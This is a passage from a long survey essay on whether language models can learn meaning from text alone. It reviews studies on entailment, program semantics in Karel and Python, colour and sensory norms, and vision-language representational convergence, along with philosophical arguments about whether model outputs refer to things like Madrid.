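The symbol $ marks the end of a text. The left side is the ratio of how often y follows x to how often the speaker stops after x, and the right side is the same ratio with y in place of x. If x entails y, then y is as uninformative after x as it is after itself, so the two ratios are equal. An ideal model of such speakers' text would therefore contain all the information needed to decide which sentences entail which.

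Extracting this information by counting sentences takes an enormous corpus. Merrill and colleagues estimated that four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A model that generalises might need fewer, but they doubted that current models could do it. Almost nobody writes the same sentence twice in a row, so training gives a model little reason to estimate p(yy) accurately.

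The 2024 paper tested the condition on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally separated them better. In one model, Pythia-12b, the signal grew stronger during pretraining, so it didn't depend on post-training. But on most of the data, entailed sentences were more likely to come next, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

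This seems to be because people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues found that 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a news collection were already entailed by the five sentences before them, orders of magnitude more than the theory predicts. Many were repetitions for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summaries or conclusions.

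So text carries information about entailment, and a model can learn some of it through prediction alone. However, the researchers needed labelled examples to discover that the sign was reversed, and a learner with only text has no such labels. The experiment also doesn't show that the models use these probabilities to judge entailment.

### A model trained on programs for a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for meaning inside a model whose training text they controlled completely. They used Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Their eight-by-eight grids contained obstacles and markers. The programs had no loops or conditions and used five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

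The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations, each run on five random grids. Each training example gave the five starting grids and the five resulting grids as text, followed by the program. The text never showed the grid partway through a program. A standard model with 350 million randomly initialized parameters was then trained to predict the next token.

To test it, Jin and Rinard gave the model new pairs of starting and final grids and had it write a program. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs produced the right final grids. It reached this level in three phases:

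- In the first half of training, the model's programs were highly repetitive and about 10% were correct. At one point it responded to every test with nine pick-up operations in a row.
- In the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy only rose to 25%.
- In the last quarter, the variety hardly changed and accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%.

Jin and Rinard mainly wanted to know whether the model kept track of the robot. While the model wrote a program, they ran the unfinished program separately to find out where the robot would be after each operation. They then trained probes on the model's activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle. At the end of the model's training, the combined score was 63.2% for the simplest probe and 82.3% for the most powerful. In the second half of the model's training,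 this score rose closely in line with the share of correct programs.

One obvious objection is that the activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from these. The probe was trained with the right answers, so it could have learned what "turn left" means even if the model hadn't.

Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the operations meant. They kept the programs and activations the same but recalculated the robot's states as if, for instance, "turn left" meant turn right. They then trained new probes to predict these altered states. If the activations held only a list of operations, a probe should learn to predict the altered states as easily as the original ones.

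| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings, so the activations must contain something specific to what the operations actually do. But the most powerful probe still scored 76.1% when all five operations had the wrong meaning, so much of its 82.3% score with the correct meanings may come from the probe itself rather than the activations.

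The last column also isn't a perfectly fair comparison. Originally, the two marker operations don't affect the robot's position or direction. After the reassignment, all five operations do, which could make the states harder to predict from any record. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because it produces a mirror image of the original path. The drop is smaller there (1.7 to 5.9 points), but I think it's the better evidence.

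### Is this the grounding that Bender and Koller allowed?

The experiment's data include grids from before and after a program runs. A pair of these grids is very much like a unit test, which Bender and Koller counted as partial grounding. The experiment therefore doesn't refute their claim about a model trained only on code, without examples of what the code does.

The result does count against their condition that developers would have to equip the learner to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard used an off-the-shelf design and trained it only to predict the next token. They did help it by putting five correct examples in the same format before every program. Code on GitHub is much messier, so the result shows only that a learner doesn't need to be specially equipped when the data are this orderly.

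### Predicting what real programs do

More recent work uses ordinary programming languages instead of toy grids, and much of it gives the model the intermediate states that Jin and Rinard left out. An execution trace lists each line of a program as it runs, with the values of the variables. In an example from *Debugging code world models* (2026), the trace of a call to f(3) records that x is 3 and that the function returns 4.

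Training on traces works well. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) reports that general-purpose models could already predict some execution steps, and that models trained on traces predicted many kinds of state almost perfectly. The model in *CWM* (2025) predicted the output of Python functions with 88% accuracy when it wrote out the full trace, and 94.0% when it reasoned in words first. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the method to models that predict a program's state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function. The training text in these studies contains the program states, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can infer states that its training text leaves out.

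Probing studies address that question more directly. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found with linear probes that models trained as coding agents represent programs internally. But *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that an outside probe may be able to read an answer that the model's own later computation can't use.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, also changed the meanings of operators, but told the models about the change. They gave eleven leading models a small version of the C language, with formal rules for what each symbol does. With the usual rules, the best models correctly predicted a program's final state up to 90% of the time. When the rules swapped the operators' meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction, or when the programs were more complex, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to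 60 percentage points.

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from pretraining instead of following the rules they are given. That is a weakness in applying new rules, but it isn't evidence that the models never learned the ordinary meaning of "+". If anything, they had learned it too well to set it aside, and many people would make the same mistake.

### What carries over to natural language

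Formal languages are good for testing claims of impossibility. A single language whose strings carry enough information to recover relations of meaning disproves the claim that strings never can, and there are now several. The negative theorem applies less well to natural languages, because it requires perfect answers across infinitely many contexts, a standard that people who understand English don't meet either.

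Natural language also depends on circumstances that a text may not mention. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculated how much this matters for recovering what a speaker intends. They divide a listener's uncertainty into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance alone. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the context is known, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove. The larger the total, the lower the ceiling on how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has learned from.

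They tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a line can amount to "have chewing gum?" and leave the viewer to see who is meant. The calculated ceiling for identifying the pronoun was about 93%. Simply reading the pronoun when it was there, and guessing "I" when it wasn't, gave 85%, and none of the six models did much better. (A second test, on descriptions of colours, also stayed below its ceiling.)

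Cheng and Cotterell take this as a limit on how far meaning can be learned from text. However, a native speaker who saw only that one line wouldn't know who was meant either, despite knowing what "you" and "I" mean. The limit applies to recovering an intent from an isolated utterance. A learner may still be able to get standing meanings from a large body of text, where the surrounding sentences often supply the missing context.

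The languages in all the formal experiments here also differ from natural language in that the value of an expression can be written down, for example as "8", "True" or a grid of symbols. A model can therefore learn the whole relation between programs and results from text alone, whereas the value of "coconut" is a fruit, which isn't text. Merrill and colleagues proved that, in principle, ideal text probabilities determine any relation between sentence meanings, provided that whenever two candidate interpretations of the language differ, the probability of some text differs too. The two-word language of "ka" and "mo" fails that condition if its speakers ask for water and food equally often.

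## How much of the perceived world can a model learn from text?

Most words in a real language are less interchangeable than "ka" and "mo". English speakers write about red and orange flames, sunsets and autumn leaves, and less often about blue ones. A model that tracks which words appear in similar contexts could therefore learn, without any images, that "orange" is more like "red" than like "blue".

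If a model does learn this, it's tempting to say that it knows what red is. That could mean any of three things:

- The model has the *structure* of colour: its representations of colour words are related to each other as the colours are.
- The model can pick out the *referent*: given some colour samples, it can tell which one is red.
- The model has the *experience* of seeing red.

A person blind from birth may know that orange lies between red and yellow, but can't sort paint samples by sight and has never seen orange. Almost all the experiments on text-only models test for structure, such as orange's position between red and yellow.

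### Colour words and colour distances

Colour is a convenient test case because psychologists have measured the differences people perceive between colours. In CIELAB, a standard colour space, each colour has three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared these distances with the similarities among colour words in three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They started from an existing survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the coordinates of the chips people had given that name. To represent each name in a model, they put it into 366 simple sentences,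 such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the vectors the model produced.

In their first method, Abdou and colleagues ranked all pairs of colour names by similarity, once in the model and once in CIELAB, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. When they shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant.

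The models had learned something about colour, but only roughly. The agreement came mostly from broad clusters. The models correctly placed "violet" close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within a cluster didn't consistently match.

The second method's results are less impressive than they look. This method trains a linear map to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the vectors of the names people had given it. The variance the map explained, minus what it explained when the colours were shuffled, reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, but simple counts of which words occur next to each other scored 0.70 to 0.72. The test chips also shared their names with the training chips, so the map could do well just by learning where each name belongs. The ranking method doesn't have this problem, because it involves no training.

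In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could extend a mapping between words and colours from a few examples. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they gave the model sixty pairs of colour names and RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. All sixty came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The scoring was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

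GPT-3 could have memorised the colour codes, since lists of them are common online. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the colour space, so that each name had a new code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. They ran a similar experiment with direction words, such as "left" and "east", in small grid worlds. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 could apply the direction words even in rotated worlds, while smaller models couldn't. This suggests that a model that has learned how such words relate to each other can apply many of them in a new setting after a few examples. But the codes and grids were also text, so GPT-3 never had to identify an actual colour.

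Models also learn some geography. In a 2021 study that Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe, Bastien Liétard and colleagues used several models' representations to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border, with better-than-chance accuracy. Larger models did better. However, people write down which countries are neighbours much more often than they write down how similar violet is to pink.

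### Sounds and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for similarity ratings. For colours, the prompt gave two hex codes, which encode RGB values, and asked how similar the colours were on a scale from 0 to 1. It included three examples with ratings from people. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human judgments.

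The best models came close to people for pitch (a correlation of 0.92), loudness (0.89) and colour (0.89), but less close for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the timbre of musical instruments (0.42). People don't agree very well about consonants either. When the researchers split their human ratings into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, against 0.90 for pitch, so GPT-4 agreed with people about consonants about as well as people agreed with each other.

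The models also reproduced some finer patterns. Western listeners judge two notes an octave apart to be more alike than notes slightly closer together or further apart, and so did the models. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 used *goluboy* for 33 of 330 colours and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers used them for 26 and 29.

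It's less clear how the models did this. Text contains both explicit statements about perception and indirect traces of it. Introductions to music theory explain octaves, and GPT-4 cited octaves when asked to justify its ratings. A model that applies a textbook rule has learned about perception from text, but a listener can hear that two notes are alike without knowing the rule.

### Ratings of thousands of words

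Colours and musical notes are narrow domains with a simple geometry. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much larger part of the vocabulary, using the 4,442 words that appear in two existing sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words, and the study used seven of their scales, including how pleasant, exciting and easy to imagine something is. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including interoception (the sense of what is happening inside one's body), and through actions of five parts of the body.

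Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and to two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. When they asked how much the model experienced "flower" by smelling, it answered that it had no body, so they made one change and asked how much human beings do.

The models' ratings correlated with the average human rating above 0.5 on most of the seven non-sensorimotor scales. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness. Correlations were significantly lower for the senses and movement.

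The researchers then compared the models with individuals, because people disagree with one another. For each scale, they tested whether a model agreed with a person less than another person would. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Trained on images? | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
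| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short on every sensory and motor scale. Xu and colleagues also compared how similar words were to one another overall, since "pasta" and "roses" may both score highly for smell but "pasta" is still closer to "noodles". For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was slightly lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, and much lower for movement. For the two Google models, agreement was already much lower for the senses.

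Xu and colleagues suggest that the weakness on movement may arise because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. More informative text would help in the first case but might not in the second. The questions were about what people experience, so a wrong answer reflects a gap in the model's knowledge of people. Lack of experience alone doesn't explain that gap, since a person who has never smelled anything could still learn that others smell roses.

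Some evidence suggests that more informative text helps. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' sensory and motor ratings. Like the unit tests that accompany Java code, the Lancaster ratings are text that includes information ordinary writing leaves out.

Newer models also give better ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 recent models on 751 nouns and 14 scales. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The estimated ceiling, based on how well people agree with each other, was 0.87. Larger models did better, but in the two Gemma models that the paper examined closely, ratings for the senses were still far below the ceiling.

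The same models did much worse when they weren't told what to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, such as sensory and social, and compared how often each word drew each category from models and from people. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. The models produced more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, they reached 78.4% of the ceiling when rating but only 31.8% when answering freely. So a model can have much of the structure without using it as people do when it answers freely.

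Text-only pretraining does not fully explain this, because many of the models had also trained on images, and models without post-training were moderately closer to people.

### When do images help?

Xu and colleagues tried to find out what training on images had added. For each scale, they measured how closely people's ratings tracked their ratings for vision. Ratings of how easy something is to imagine tracked vision ratings closely (0.69), while taste ratings hardly did (0.01). The models trained on images improved most on the scales closest to vision, as would be expected if images were responsible for the differences between the models. A scale's association with vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

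But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has kept the details secret. Other results in the same study suggest that these differences mattered. In the comparison with individuals, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste and GPT-4 only 0.05, although pictures reveal little about taste. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it fell 1.79 standard deviations short on vision, hardly better than PaLM's 2.10. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the older models' average by about as much for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15).

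Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. They say this supports their conclusion, since both models still struggled with finer sensory and motor features. However, DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result also suggests that GPT-4 may not have needed images to do as well as it did.

A cleaner test is to train models from scratch with and without images. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas did this in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023), using training sets of different sizes. They tested, for instance, whether the models learned which words are similar and what features things have. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when the models had little data, and learning from rich text sometimes cancelled the benefit. The images did provide information that the text didn't, since models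 that relied mainly on images learned different things about words than models that relied mainly on text. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that existing methods of combining the two made poor use of the images.

This fits the comparison with DeepSeek-V3. A child hears a small fraction of the language a large model trains on. GPT-3's training text alone would take a person about 20,000 years to read, according to Xu and colleagues. Seeing things may therefore help children a great deal in learning words but add much less for a model that has processed most of the web.

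### Do vision and language models converge?

If text and images reflect the same world, models trained on either might come to represent it in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that this is already happening. They argue that as models become more capable and learn more tasks, fewer representations will work for all those tasks, so models trained on different data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which here correspond to images and text.

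To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. The vision model turns each picture into a vector, and the language model does the same for each caption.
2. For each picture, the researchers find the *k* pictures with the closest vectors.
3. For that picture's caption, they find the *k* captions with the closest vectors.
4. They count how many items appear in both lists, and divide by *k*.

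The score for item *i* is therefore:

s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Here N_image(i) and N_text(i) are the two lists of neighbours. The overall score is the average over all items, and is 1 if the two models always agree on the neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored when compared with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) adds that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions in human judgments.

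The scores are low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 items and *k* = 10, and got 0.135 for the language model OpenLlama and the vision model DINOv2. On average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. That is still far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance.

Koepke and colleagues argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars as possible neighbours, so it has the same neighbours in both models. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored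 between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly enlarged collections, so size alone can't explain the drop. The score for vision and language stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. With that many neighbours, the models mainly have to agree on broad categories.

Even with more detailed captions, language models agreed with vision models less than vision models agreed with each other. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that reflects mostly broad structure, but only 51% to 58% on a measure of the full ordering of similarities.

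Another criticism is about the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, rises with model size even when the models don't really agree. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the evidence from close neighbours remained. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which things are near each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods were coarse too, because they also covered about 1% of the collection.

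*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design. But this result counts less against the agreement between neighbours in pictures and captions, because it compared language models with each other and used CKA, which Gröger and colleagues had found unreliable.

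Critics dispute whether better language models still align better with vision. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that recent models no longer followed the trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the short, noisy Wikipedia captions partly explain this. With careful descriptions written by people, the correlation between alignment and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 across 21 language models, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. Summarising the descriptions to a tenth of their length only reduced the correlation to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Alignment also rose with scores on science questions, but not significantly with scores on mathematics.

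On the better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. This was higher than the scores for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results restore support for the trend in coarse structure but don't address the criticism about fine detail.

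### Could matching structures connect words to things?

Anders Søgaard, a co-author of the colour study, has argued that structure could be enough to work out what words refer to. He imagines a radio that learns colour words from talk shows and also has a one-pixel camera. From the talk shows, it learns how similar the words are, and the camera gives it colours to compare. It can then look for the pairing of words and colours that makes the two sets of similarities fit, without being told which word goes with which colour.

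Suppose the radio has learned three words, X, Y and Z. The distance between X and Y is 1, between Y and Z it is 3, and between X and Z it is 4. From the camera it knows that red and orange are 1 apart, orange and green 3 apart, and red and green 4 apart. The only pairing that fits is X with red, Y with orange and Z with green. If all three distances were equal, all six possible pairings would fit equally well, which is the problem with "ka" and "mo". In general, the radio needs the pairing π that makes this total as small as possible:

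Σ |d_words(i, j) − d_colours(π(i), π(j))|

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j, and π(i) is the colour paired with word i.

Matching colour names to colours from similarities alone is much harder with real data. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to pair 18 names with 18 colours, and in Abdou and colleagues' results the similarities among the names matched those among the colours only loosely, so a wrong pairing could easily fit better than the right one.

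Søgaard points out that the vocabularies of two languages can be aligned without a dictionary. He also tested a link between words and pictures, using BERT and a vision model trained on labelled photographs. After learning from a small number of matched pairs, a linear map from the pictures to the words placed the right word among the nearest 100, out of 79,059 candidates, for 68% of the pictures. This is far better than chance, and precision rose with the size of the language model. But the experiment used matched pairs, so it doesn't show that a model could link words to pictures without them.

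There is some evidence that images can be matched to words without labelled pairs. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues that did this, although they note that it used only small sets of categories. Coarse agreement between images and words might be enough to tell dogs from cars but not one breed of dog from another.

If such matching works on a larger scale, it would undermine Bender and Koller's photograph example, because a close enough match between the two structures would provide the missing connection between pictures and words.

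A text-only model, like the octopus, has no photographs to match. In Søgaard's experiment, a second model supplied the pictures, and Søgaard did the matching. A text-only model may have a structure that someone else can match to the world, but it can't pick out a red sample if it has no way to receive one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that similarity between internal structures doesn't settle what they represent. Philosophers disagree about whether structure is enough for reference and whether a model can refer to red without being able to pick it out.

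### Structure without experience

People who have never seen colour can still know some of its structure, including how sighted people associate colours with other properties. Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age thought so too, though less strongly. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) points out that many people blind from birth also associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with "hot". They presumably learned these associations from how other people talk.

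So when a language model rates colours as people do, that isn't evidence that it has experienced them, or that text-only models are like blind people in other ways. Blind people can touch a hot stove and lift a heavy box, so they can connect "hot" and "heavy" to their senses even when they can't do this for "red".

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) distinguishes three things that usually occur together in sensing: input from the outside world, conscious experience, and picture-like representation. They can occur separately, since mental imagery needs no input and some perception is unconscious. A camera would give a model visual input, but wouldn't by itself show that the model experiences anything. Chalmers argues that a being with no senses at all could still think, for instance about arithmetic, but accepts that it couldn't have some kinds of thought. Thought about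 red is a likely example, because sensory representation may be part of the ordinary concept of red.

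## Can a model's words refer to things without senses or intentions?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." A person can say this without having seen Madrid, so the example avoids the special problems of words like "red". But something must connect the word "Madrid" to one particular city. Philosophers disagree about what makes this connection, and about whether it exists for a language model's output.

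People who disagree about whether a model's words refer to things are often answering different questions. Suppose a model writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain." One question is whether the sentence is meaningful and "Madrid" in it refers to the city. Another is whether the model itself means that Madrid is the capital. A third is whether the model has any thoughts about Madrid. The answers can differ. Someone who reads a Finnish sentence aloud without knowing Finnish produces a meaningful sentence but doesn't mean anything by it.

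In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider only the question about the sentence. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are an accident and refer to nobody. They then imagine a student, Luke, texting the same words. Luke's claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but his "Peano" still refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Is the chatbot's "Madrid" more like the ants' tracks or Luke's message?

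Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. Their output is meaningful only if they have communicative intentions.
3. They have no communicative intentions.

Each claim has philosophers who reject it.

### The case for intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by arguing that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion and that models don't have such intentions.

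Their first example involves an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they assume she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention counts for more than her listeners' reasonable interpretation.

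Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" most naturally refers to Maya. But if Sita can only see that far with her glasses on, "she" probably refers to Sita. The meaning of words like "tall" also depends on what the speaker has in mind. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, who average 102 to 109 cm, and false if the comparison is with people in general.

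Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a general argument, which applies even to sentences like "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Marks have no meaning by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give the same marks different meanings. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car's trunk in Britain. A speaker has to be using one particular set of conventions, and they argue that this requires beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to express something with them.

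These beliefs and intentions can be implicit. If a thought about a flying mammal leads Sita to say "bat", that is enough for her to intend the mammal, even if she couldn't explain what a convention is. A young child could meet this standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model can't:

- Tokens suit efficient processing and may not be units of meaning.
- The token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.
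- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language.
- Training only rewards predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens.
- The choice of each token is partly random. Sita might word an answer in several ways, but they would all express the same belief, whereas a model can give inconsistent answers to one question.

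The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Each layer of the network then adjusts a token's vector according to the words around it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Stone and Stojnić cite experiments in which models distinguished fine-grained senses of words. So a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these states affect its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the states only reflect which words occur together. But then the dispute is about what it takes to have a concept of a bat, which facts about tokens don't settle.

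The other reasons are also inconclusive. Nerve cells fire in much the same way whether a signal comes from the eye or the ear, so it isn't clear why a network's vectors would need a label. Inconsistent answers, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, do suggest that no single belief lies behind them, but this objection doesn't apply to a model that outputs "Madrid" every time.

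Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn so much from meaningless outputs because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the words. For example, if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly," the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. On this view, a person can gain real knowledge, about Madrid for example, from a meaningless string. This knowledge doesn't come from testimony, because nobody has told the person anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open what kind of knowledge it is.

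This explains why readers choose one interpretation over another, but not why the chosen interpretation is so often true, which would be astonishing if ants had made the marks. Any explanation of that has to include the fact that the model learned from text by people who were writing about bats and Madrid.

### Reference through history

People can talk about Aristotle even though no one alive has met him. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil who has never heard of Aristotle that Aristotle wrote the *Odyssey*. The pupil now has a false belief about Aristotle, not a true belief about Homer. So the name doesn't refer to whoever best fits what the pupil believes. The pupil uses it for whoever the teacher means by it, and the teacher got the name from someone else, in a chain that goes back to people who knew Aristotle.

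Externalism is the view that what words refer to depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to a different liquid on each planet.

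Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The training text is more than a set of shapes, because the people who wrote "Madrid" in it were continuing a history of use that leads back to the city. That history can determine what the word refers to even if the model has no access to it, just as Luke can refer to Peano while being wrong about who he was.

Bender and Koller argued that a model can't learn the relation between words and their meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world whether or not the model has learned that relation, so the two positions conflict less directly than they may seem to.

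The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the community whose use of "Madrid" traces back to the city. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need a minimal, implicit intention to use words as their community does. They don't claim that models have this intention, but they warn against expecting more of models than of children.

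Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this general intention isn't enough. Someone who intends to use "bat" as English speakers do could still mean either the animal or the sports equipment, so the speaker also needs a more specific intention. However, "Madrid" has few plausible referents in an answer about Spain. Rhee describes a related theory by Koch (2025), who defends inherited reference for proper names and certain other "paradigm terms". A city's name is one of the easiest cases for this approach.

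In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed an account of reference that doesn't depend on intentions. On this account, a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Madrid is the source of most of what people write about "Madrid", so the word refers to Madrid. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. If most of the training text about "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, then a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A version of the theory that sorted uses of a name by context could avoid this problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that most effects don't represent their causes, so reference must require more than a causal link.

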